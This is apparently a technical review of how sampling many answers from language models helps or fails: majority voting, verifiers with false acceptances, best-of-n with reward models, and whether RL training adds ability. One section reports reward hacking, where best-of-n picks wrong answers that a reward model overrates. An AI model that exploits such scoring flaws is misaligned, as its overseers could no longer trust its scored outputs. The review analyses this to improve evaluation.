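Voting needs no training, answer key or second model, and it often improves considerably on a single sample. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an early result from PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, which scored 56.5% on GSM8K's school-level math problems with one sample and 74.4% with a vote among 40. According to the guide, voting reaches diminishing returns at around 40 samples.

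Bay and Yearick report a similar gain on GSM8K for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 77% with a single sample to 87% with the vote. The vote raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 93% to 97%. Coverage was at or near 100% for both models, so the selection gap was about 13 points for the smaller one and three for the larger. When a model is right more often, its most common answer is also more likely to be correct.

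Voting works on such problems because, in the words of *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026), "Correct answers cluster while errors disperse". A shopping bill, for example, has one correct total, but mistakes in adding it up can produce many different wrong ones. The paper compares voting with a method that scores each response by the geometric spread of the model's internal representation of it. That method got worse with more samples, since a larger set is more likely to include a wrong answer with an unusually high score. Voting avoids this problem because a single odd sample has very little effect on the result.

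Voting helps most when a model's wrong answers are scattered. On the 500 MATH problems, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct got only 20% of the problems right in more than half of its samples, but the vote returned the right answer for 45%. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but where its errors were spread across different answers.

### When more votes lower accuracy

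Accuracy can fall as the number of samples grows, although the Hitchhiker's Guide also states that it never does. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks and varied the number of samples in the vote. On AVERITEC, a set of 500 claims to be fact-checked, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples increased from 2 to 1,000. The same happened when the model discarded answers it judged wrong before the vote.

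Two of the claims show why. On one, 67% of samples were correct, so a large enough vote was always right. On the other, 34% were correct and 56% shared a wrong answer, so a large enough vote was always wrong. On a benchmark with both kinds of question, accuracy can rise at first if the vote quickly settles on the right answers to the easy ones, then fall as it slowly settles on wrong answers to the hard ones.

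Suppose that 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions are easy, with 85% of samples correct, and the rest are hard, with 40% correct. A single sample is right 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 67% of the time. A majority vote among five samples is right 71% of the time, but a vote among 101 is right only 61% of the time. As the number of samples grows, the vote approaches getting every easy question right and every hard one wrong, for an accuracy of 60%, which is lower than that of a single sample.

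The turning point follows from what two extra votes do. On a question with success rate $p$, going from $K$ votes to $K+2$ changes the accuracy by an amount proportional to

$$(2p-1)\,[p(1-p)]^{(K+1)/2}$$

This is positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones. In the example, $p(1-p)$ is 0.1275 for the easy questions and 0.24 for the hard ones, so the gains shrink faster than the losses. Chen and colleagues' formula for the best number of votes gives 5.2 here, which agrees with the peak at five. But their theorem about when accuracy changes direction has its conditions reversed, and would wrongly predict that accuracy in this example keeps rising.

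They also showed that a curve fitted to a small set of questions with known answers can predict the best number of votes for a benchmark. This helps someone who expects many similar questions, but it gives one number for all of them and doesn't identify the questions on which voting will pick the wrong answer.

Voting can also raise overall accuracy while lowering the chance of a correct answer on most individual questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, it raised accuracy from 27.3% to 31.3% but lowered that chance on 65.7% of the questions.

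These figures are compatible because the gains were larger than the losses. If a model is right in 20% of its samples on a question and the vote is always wrong, voting loses 20 points, but it gains 55 on a question where it raises accuracy from 45% to 100%. Voting still makes sense for someone who only cares about the total score. But the benefit was fragile. On the 151 questions that Bahuguna had set aside for the main test, Qwen scored 31.8% with or without voting.

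The test is also hard for voting. With four options, errors can spread over only three wrong answers, and the question writers made those answers plausible. Llama's single-sample score was barely above the 25% expected from random guessing, so Qwen's result is more informative.

### Does agreement show when to trust the vote?

If voting helps on some problems and hurts on others, it would be useful to know whether it will help on a new one. The obvious clue is how strongly the samples agree.

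*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) works out when agreement among samples is a reliable sign that an answer is right. A wrong answer can win by a large margin only if many samples make the same error. Suppose no wrong answer ever accounts for more than $1/L$ of a model's errors. The model then gives any particular wrong answer with probability at most $1/L$, so an answer with a higher probability must be right. With $L=2$, any answer with a probability above one half is right. With $L=1$, all the errors may be the same, so even unanimous agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

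The paper also estimated $L$ on problems whose modal answer was wrong. The median was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, so the winner would need a share of about 67% to 75%. On many problems, the errors were more concentrated than these medians suggest. Calculating $L$ requires knowing which answer is correct, so a user can't calculate it for a new problem.

Bahuguna's results show that agreement among samples can be a weak clue to the right answer. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was right on 52.5% of the questions, compared with about 30% at lower levels of agreement. For Llama, accuracy was slightly lower at the highest level of agreement (28.6%) than at the lowest (30.4%).

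Bahuguna then used agreement to decide how many samples to draw. The system drew eight samples, accepted the most common answer if it appeared in at least 75% of them, and otherwise held a vote among 64. With Qwen, this rule scored 36.8%, compared with 36.9% for always using 64 samples. It used about 40 samples per question on average, so it saved computation without making the answers more accurate.

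The probabilities Qwen assigned to its own answers didn't help to choose between competing samples either. By the time it wrote the letter of its chosen option, it was almost always nearly certain. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, it typically favored its chosen letter over the next most likely one by hundreds of millions to one. On a given question, it wasn't detectably more confident in correct samples than in wrong ones.

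Stronger models make fewer errors, but the errors that remain can be just as consistent. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on several versions of each question, all with the same meaning. According to Bahuguna's summary, the models got about nine in ten of the finance questions right, but 60% of their errors were highly consistent across versions. In 77.7% of these consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to all three variants. The share was 100% when only the order of the options changed and 68.5% for paraphrased questions.

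If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, a vote will select that answer. Rewording the question before sampling again can expose only mistakes that depend on the wording. Bahuguna concludes that doing better probably requires a signal from outside the model's own samples, such as a trained verifier.

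## What if the verifier makes mistakes?

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits how often the returned answer is right, and drawing more samples can't raise that limit. The limit is lowest on the hardest problems. Proof checkers such as Lean's avoid this error, but most verifiers don't. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that most studies of best-of-n assume an accurate verifier, although unit tests can miss unusual inputs and checkers for mathematics often accept only some of the valid answers.

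### The limit on resampling

Suppose a system draws samples for one problem until the verifier accepts one, then returns that answer. A share $p$ of the samples is correct. The verifier accepts a share $T$ of the correct samples and a share $F$ of the wrong ones, so $F$ is the false acceptance rate. Out of all samples, a share $pT$ is correct and passes the check, and a share $(1-p)F$ is wrong but passes anyway. The returned answer is therefore right with probability

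$$\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}$$

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. Taking more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept something, but the proportion of accepted answers that are correct stays the same.

Suppose a model is right 1% of the time and a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. Of 10,000 samples, the verifier accepts all 100 correct ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted answers are right. With a thousand samples, coverage on this problem is over 99.99%, but the system still returns a wrong answer five times out of six.

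*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the chance of returning a right answer from $N$ samples is this limit multiplied by $1-(1-s)^N$, where $s$ is the share of samples the verifier accepts. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample. In the example, the chance of returning a right answer is 8% with ten samples and almost 17%, the limit, with a hundred.

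Before the check, the odds that a sample is right are $p$ to $1-p$. Acceptance by the verifier multiplies those odds by $T/F$, so if correct answers become ten times rarer, the false acceptance rate $F$ has to fall about tenfold to keep accepted answers equally reliable. The table assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer.

| Share of samples that are correct | Limit if F = 5% | Limit if F = 1% | Limit if F = 0.1% | F needed for a 90% limit |
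|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | 11% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% | 0.011% |

Large numbers of attempts therefore help least on the problems that the model rarely solves, which are the ones that need them. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, even a verifier that accepts only one in a thousand wrong answers will be wrong about half the time when it accepts an answer. A less accurate verifier is good enough for a problem that the model solves half the time, but that problem doesn't need a thousand attempts.

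Rejecting correct answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half of the correct ones, the system needs about twice as many samples but loses nothing else. False rejections matter more when the system has only one attempt. Iyengar used stored runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with a language model scoring each repair. With one run per issue, rejecting every repair that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

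The same asymmetry appears when a system divides a fixed number of attempts among many problems. With a good verifier, it can stop working on a problem once it has a solution and use the remaining attempts on others. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) replayed stored samples and used a related model's past results to choose which unsolved problem to try next. On the hardest set, this raised the share of problems solved from 14% to 27% at an average of 16 attempts per problem. The benefit remained when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones.

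### Weak models with imperfect tests

This limit also means that a weak model can't catch up with a strong one by resampling if the strong model's single answers are right more often than the weak model's accepted answers. For a model that is right 1% of the time to match one that is right 60% of the time, the verifier would have to be about 150 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one.

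*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) made this comparison for code. It used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems for which other researchers had written much larger sets of extra tests. The study used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to decide whether a program was actually correct. Each model generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

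Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the extended tests more often. For many of the weaker models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so even unlimited attempts wouldn't have let those models match it. One typical faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted every number to an integer. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

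More attempts can even make the result worse if wrong programs do damage. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In it, 58% of problems are easy, with 87% of samples correct, and the rest are hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. These figures give the following results:

| Attempts allowed | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program | Returns nothing | Correct minus wrong |
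|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 45 points |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% | 47 points |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 12% | 46 points |
| Unlimited | 72% | 28% | 0% | 43 points |

The first attempt settles most of the easy problems, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones. Among programs that pass the tests, 84% of those from the first attempt are correct, but only 42% of those from the third are. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, two attempts are best. If it does twice as much harm, one is best, even without counting the computation that more attempts would take.

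The measured curves had the same shape. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. The exact number varies a lot, though. For the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, for reasons the researchers couldn't find. Most of the effect came from coding problems whose tests were poor, so better tests would remove much of it.

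A verifier can accept a larger share of a stronger model's wrong programs. Iyengar used the same public data and found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, who measured what share of accepted programs were wrong. A strong model's mistakes are more often subtle enough to pass, but it makes fewer of them. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time with $F$ = 1.5%, and a strong one is right 90% of the time with $F$ = 31%. Then 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are right, compared with 97% of the strong model's. The false acceptance rate depends on both the verifier and the model, so anyone who switches to a new model has to measure it again.

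The tests behind the coverage results have flaws too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite have tests that can give different results for the same code. Two of these problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, and some of the models' repairs passed on only some runs. Repeated sampling gives such repairs more chances to pass by luck, although the results looked similar when the researchers left these problems out. The CodeContests tests made the opposite error, rejecting solutions that the dataset lists as correct for 35 of the 122 problems the researchers could check.

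### When a wrong answer gets the highest score

A reward model's score reflects both an answer's quality and the reward model's errors. As the number of samples in best-of-n grows, the top-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be one that the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) made this problem, also called reward hacking, widely known.

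Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out when it happens on problems with a right answer. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $m$ scores is roughly

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$$

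The mean matters most when there are few samples. With many, the square root grows and the spread $\sigma$ takes over. Suppose correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The exact average top scores are then:

| Answers of each kind | Highest correct score | Highest wrong score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
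| 10 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

The reward model gives correct answers higher scores on average, which helps best-of-n when there are only a few samples. With hundreds of samples, best-of-n usually returns a wrong answer, and its accuracy on this problem eventually falls towards zero. If the scores follow bell curves, this rise and fall happens when correct answers have a higher mean score but wrong answers' scores are more spread out.

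Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point as

$$n^\star \approx \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where $c$ stands for correct and $w$ for wrong. This gives only a rough idea of the scale. In the example it comes to about 7, although the exact averages cross at just under 30 answers of each kind. It is also very sensitive to the spread. If the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.25 instead of 1.5, the estimate would be about 3,000.

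Here too, selecting a correct answer is harder when correct answers are rare. If one sample in a hundred is correct, a thousand samples contain about 10 correct answers and 990 wrong ones. Even if the scores of both groups have a standard deviation of 1, the top correct score averages 2.5 and the top wrong score 3.2. With equal spreads, a correct answer would eventually score highest, but only after a very large number of samples.

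To see whether real reward models behave this way, Yano and colleagues used six of them to score Brown and colleagues' stored samples, covering 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. With more samples, accuracy rose and then fell in some settings, and the gap between accuracy and coverage often widened. They also tried to predict from the scores alone when accuracy on each problem would start to fall, by fitting two bell curves and treating the one with the higher average as the correct answers. Stopping at that point improved accuracy on the datasets where it would otherwise have fallen. This method can't help when the reward model gives wrong answers the higher average score, because it then treats them as correct.

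In practice, most of the benefit of best-of-n comes from the first few samples. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, examined 185 collections of scored answers and found that the median curve was within about three percentage points of its best value by ten samples. They also explain why a small trial can't show that a large number of samples is safe. Suppose one sample in 11,000 is wrong but outscores everything else. Such samples would lower the accuracy of best-of-1,024 by up to nine percentage points, yet a trial with a thousand samples would probably contain none.

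### Combining verifiers

If one verifier isn't accurate enough, several together may be. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by nine. If a model is right 1% of the time, 8% of the answers this verifier accepts will be correct. If two such verifiers make independent errors and both must accept an answer, the share rises to 45%, and with three it rises to 88%. All three verifiers accept only 73% of correct answers, so the system has to make up for the rejected ones by generating more samples.

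The difficulty is to know how much to trust each verifier. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system called Weaver that estimates this with almost no answer key. It combines reward models with judges, which are language models that have instructions to assess answers. If two verifiers err independently, the share of answers that both accept is

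$$pT_1T_2+(1-p)F_1F_2$$

The system can observe this share for every pair and estimate $p$ from a few marked questions. With 33 verifiers, there are 66 unknown acceptance rates but 528 pairs, so it can search for the rates that best fit all the observed shares. It then gives the more accurate verifiers more weight and leaves out the worst.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Average accuracy was as follows:

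| Method | Right answer returned |
|---|---|
| One sample | 68.4% |
| Equal-weight average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| The top-ranked reward model alone | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 91.9% |

Weaver recovered about four fifths of the gain that a perfect verifier would have given. It slightly beat a single answer from o3-mini, OpenAI's more heavily trained reasoning model of early 2025, which scored 86.7%. This is one of the better cases for extra samples substituting for training, but the gain also depended on knowledge in the verifiers, which were separately trained models with up to 72 billion parameters.

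The method depends on the verifiers making different mistakes, and its gains shrank as the researchers added verifiers that shared the same biases on hard questions. It also had trouble with AIMO 2024, a set of olympiad-style problems where very few samples were correct. A verifier that works well on one kind of question may also be a poor choice for another. Iyengar tested Weaver's published scores on answers from an older model, Llama 3.1 70B. On 500 MATH problems, choosing the top-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, the larger collection of science questions behind GPQA Diamond, it was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single call to a judge.

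### Asking the same verifier again

Asking a verifier the same question repeatedly and taking the majority verdict removes random slips but makes consistent mistakes more likely. Iyengar constructed an example in which a verifier always accepts 90% of correct answers and never accepts the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% are convincing, and the verifier accepts them on three calls out of four. It accepts the other 40% on one call in twenty.

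With one call, the false acceptance rate is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 47%. With very many calls, the majority vote always accepts the convincing wrong answers and never the others, so the rate rises to 60%. The acceptance rate for correct answers stays at 90%. If 40% of the samples are correct, the limit on accuracy from resampling falls from 0.561 to 0.500.

Repetition can also help. If the judge instead accepts each correct answer on 60% of calls, the majority verdict eventually accepts all of them, and the limit rises from 0.460 to 0.526 even though the false acceptance rate also rises. In general, more calls lower the limit only if they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances.

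Real judges show both patterns. Iyengar drew calls at random from eight language-model judges and compared a single call with the majority vote of nine. On the 500 MATH problems, a single call accepted 93% of correct answers but also 51% of wrong ones, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using nine calls changed final accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, it cut false acceptances by about a quarter and raised final accuracy by 1.2 points with four samples and 4.8 points with 64.

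### More samples don't show which one is right

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves that correct answers may be impossible to recognise even when they are plentiful. For example, a task might have a thousand possible answers, only one of them wrong, and a model might give each answer equally often whichever one is wrong. Even a million samples would then give no information about which answer to avoid. A selector that has only those samples can't reliably do better than a coin toss when it compares the wrong answer with a right one.

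This is a worst case. Real models usually don't give right and wrong answers equally often, which is why voting works on many problems. But it shows that producing a correct answer and recognizing it need separate sources of information. Running the code, checking the proof or looking something up can provide the information needed to recognize a correct answer when more samples don't.

Repeated calls can make even a weak judge reliable. If a judge compares two answers and prefers the right one with probability $\tfrac12+\sigma$, independently on each call, Condorcet's theorem applies, and the majority of $r$ calls is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2r\sigma^2}$. If the judge is right only 55% of the time, the majority of a thousand calls is wrong less than 1% of the time. As with voting, repetition makes errors more likely on any pair where the judge prefers the wrong answer more often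 than the right one.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues varied what a judge could see while keeping the candidate solutions fixed. The candidates were repairs by the model Qwen3.6-27B for the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and at least one was correct for 79.2% of the issues. When the judge could also look at the project's code, the share of pairs it judged correctly rose from 54% to 59% (with ties counting half), and the share of issues resolved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%. The system therefore recovered 40% of the possible gain instead of 24%.

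### Is checking easier than solving?

The argument that many attempts can replace a better mind usually depends on checking being easier than solving. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check and perhaps an hour to solve. This holds fully for Lean proofs, however hard they were to find. When the checker is a language model, the evidence is mixed.

Some results show that small models can check answers well. Using verifiers of at most 8 billion parameters, Weaver raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 57.2% with majority voting to 70.0%. A 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate Weaver's combined scores kept more than 98% of Weaver's accuracy on questions from the same benchmarks. On the harder MATH problems, where coverage was 75.0%, the selection method of Sunkaraneni and colleagues raised accuracy from 48.8% to 71.2%. In Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, a task-specific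 check recovered essentially all of the gain.

Models that check their own work have done worse. When the model checked its own 100 answers in the Weaver comparison, it averaged 68.2% over the four benchmarks, no better than returning the first answer. (The paper's table prints an average of 66.9%, which doesn't match the four scores beside it.) A model that misreads a question while solving it is likely to misread it again while checking. Other models aren't always better judges, either. Bae found that most of the reward models he tested on hard problems could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones. In one case Sunkaraneni and colleagues examined, a judge's preferences matched correctness so poorly that using it was worse than not selecting at all.

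How easy an answer is to check depends on its form. A bare number gives a checker almost nothing to inspect, so the checker may have to solve the problem again. A written derivation helps only if right answers come with sound derivations. In Yue and Qu's geometry study, a strict check of the reasoning would have rejected nearly all the correct answers too. On a set of hard formal proof problems, a learned selector raised the success rate from 19.5% to 25.0%, though the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.064). Lean would have found every correct proof among the same candidates, for a success rate of 32.3%.

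Comparing answers seems to work better than grading them one at a time. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of the GSM8K school math problems, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that pairwise comparison recovered 77–80% of the possible gain with two, four or eight candidates. Grading each answer separately recovered less as the number of candidates grew, because ties for the top grade rose from 56% to 93% of cases.

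A model can be much better at checking answers than at solving problems and still accept mostly wrong answers. If it solves a problem on 1% of attempts and correctly judges 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, then by the formula only 16% of the answers it accepts would be right.

Conditions are much better for an imperfect verifier when the model already solves most problems. Sunkaraneni and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small and cheap model, eight times on each issue in SWE-bench Verified. A single run resolved 67.0% of the issues. To choose among the eight candidate repairs without seeing the hidden tests, the system had critics discard suspicious ones and then compared the rest in pairs. It resolved 76.4% of the issues, close to the coverage of 79.0%, the share for which at least one candidate was correct. That equals the published score of Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model.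 A version with slightly less judging resolved 76.2% at $1.10 per issue, compared with a reported $1.05 for Opus, though the comparison is rough because the costs come from different set-ups. For 89% of the issues that the system still missed, none of the eight candidates was correct, and doubling the number of candidates to 16 raised coverage by only 0.2 points.

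## Can the gains from many attempts be trained into a single better model?

Training can build much of the gain from many attempts into a single model if a reliable verifier checks the attempts. A model trained on its own successful samples can learn to solve problems in one attempt that used to take it dozens. Researchers disagree about whether this training also lets the model solve problems it couldn't have solved before in any practical number of attempts.

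A verifier that selects among attempts has to do so again for every new problem. Training uses the verifier earlier, on problems where someone already knows the answers or a program can check them. The trained model can then answer new problems without a verifier, which makes training the most direct way to turn many attempts into a better model.

### How the loop works

The loop has four steps:

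1. Draw several samples from the model for each of many training problems.
2. Mark each sample with a verifier.
3. Adjust the model's parameters so that accepted samples become more likely.
4. Repeat with the adjusted model.

The simplest method keeps only the accepted samples and trains the model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also makes the rejected samples less likely. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes this second method as central to recent breakthroughs in language model reasoning.

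A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), draws a group of samples for each problem and gives each sample a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. It then calculates

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Training makes samples with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one sample in eight is correct, it gets about 2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero, and the model learns nothing from that group.

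Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts. With 64 samples, it has a 73% chance of solving the problem at least once. If training raises its success rate to 50%, a single sample does as well as 34 did before, and two samples do better than 64. The correct answer is also easier to pick out, because it now usually wins a majority vote.

### Does training add ability?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence against the view that training adds new ability. In its experiments, trained models did better than the original models with few samples, but the original models overtook them with many. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B's scores on 821 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, changed during GRPO training on other problems from the collection.

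| Training steps | Accuracy with one sample | Coverage with 256 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled single-sample accuracy and lowered coverage by about five points. The gap between them shrank from 59 points to 36, so training turned some coverage into accuracy, but most of the gap remained. Coverage fell mainly in the later steps. In a comparison of six training algorithms that included the 150-step model, coverage ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, close to its starting level.

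The same pattern appeared with other models and tasks. On Minerva, another set of mathematical problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 samples. With up to 1,024 samples per problem, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

Lucky guesses could explain part of the AIME result, since a model whose answers vary more makes more different guesses. But Yue and colleagues read the correct solutions to the hardest AIME problems and found that the starting model had produced a valid derivation for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a guess has little chance of passing all the tests.

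Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reached a similar conclusion with only eight samples per problem. On physics and mathematics problems, Yang compared 20 released models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with the models they were trained from, and divided each change in accuracy into three parts. Finishing means answering before the token budget runs out, reliability means being right once finished, and reach means solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight samples, minus problems that only the starting model solved. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang drew more samples or read the solutions.

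With a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per answer, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. On problems where training had helped most at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% when Yang gave them 64,000 tokens. Shorter answers aren't evidence of a new skill, though they save computation, which matters when comparing methods at equal compute.

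The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a strict sense training can only shift probability among texts the model could already produce. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports a programming problem that a model solved in none of 1,024 attempts before training and in 74 afterwards. Even this may not be a new ability, because a model with a success rate of 0.1% would fail 1,024 times in a row about 36% of the time. How much the distinction matters to a user depends on the success rate before training. If it was one in a hundred, a verifier and a few hundred samples would have done the same job. If it was one in a million, nobody would have drawn enough samples, so the ability is new for practical purposes.

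### Why coverage can shrink

If a problem's success rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, coverage at 256 samples falls from 92% to 2.5%. The average accuracy of a single sample barely changes, because the problem's success rate was already only 1%.

Take an imaginary benchmark on which training raises the success rate from 20% to 60% for four fifths of the problems and lowers it from 1% to 0.01% for the rest:

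| Samples per problem | Coverage before training | Coverage after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 48% |
| 8 | 68% | 80% |
| 64 | 89% | 80% |
| 256 | 98% | 81% |

The starting model overtakes the trained one at 16 samples, so it is the better choice here for someone with a good verifier and a large budget. The trained model is better for someone who can draw only one sample or has no way to choose among many.

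Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains why the problems a model rarely solves are the ones it may stop solving. When the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of eight-sample groups contain no correct answer, so it is almost never rewarded for the right approach. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the same parameters and makes the model's answers less varied. The rare correct solution can disappear before the model has been rewarded for it often enough.

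Zhou proposes training normally only on problems that the starting model solves at least once in eight tries, and penalising drift from the starting model on the others. Zhou reports that Qwen2.5-7B's coverage on Omni-MATH reached 73.0% at 256 samples with this method, compared with 68.3% for ordinary GRPO. The arithmetic behind the explanation is sound, but the measurements are doubtful. The scores for the starting model and the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, so they add no independent confirmation. The counts of lost problems are also inconsistent, with 654 in the rarely solved group but only 201 across all groups.

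### Training that widens coverage

Some training does extend coverage, most clearly when it uses solutions from outside the model. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised coverage at every number of samples they tried. Their example was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, needed much less outside help. In each of three rounds, they drew 256 samples per training problem to identify those the model could barely solve or just failed to solve. They trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems and then ran ordinary GRPO. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500), coverage at 256 samples rose by an average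 of 9.8 points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points with GRPO alone.

The individual changes behind that small average loss range from −18 points for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500 to +24 for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. Some of the starting scores also look too low. Qwen3-8B started at 20.3% on MATH500 with one sample, but *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 82.3% for a model of the same name. The prompt, the length limit or something else in the set-up may have held the starting models back. If so, part of the gain would come from removing that obstacle.

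*AuXSpec* (2026) offers better evidence that training can add new ability. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write specifications, which are formal statements of what a program should do. With 256 samples, the model solved 85.7% of the test problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after it. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, while the reverse was true of one problem. Eight samples from the trained model solved more problems than 256 from the starting model. The gap was narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 samples to 10.6 at 256, but the starting model would have needed far more samples to close it.

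*AuXSpec* also cites earlier work in which prolonged training extended coverage most where the starting model was weak. That could explain why results on specifications differed from those on competition mathematics, which Qwen models already handle well given enough attempts. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the main study of prolonged training, ProRL (2025), argued that some problems became solvable that the starting model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. Yang's comparison included a later model, ProRL v2, and attributed all of its gain on physics, within its training limit of 8,000 tokens, to finishing. This doesn't refute the original claim, which concerned other problems and many more samples, but it shows that a gain in speed can easily be mistaken for a gain in ability.

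Changes to the method can also help. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) used smaller, weaker models to write the beginnings of solutions, and found that the gains in coverage grew with the number of samples. The weaker models presumably helped more by adding variety than by adding knowledge.

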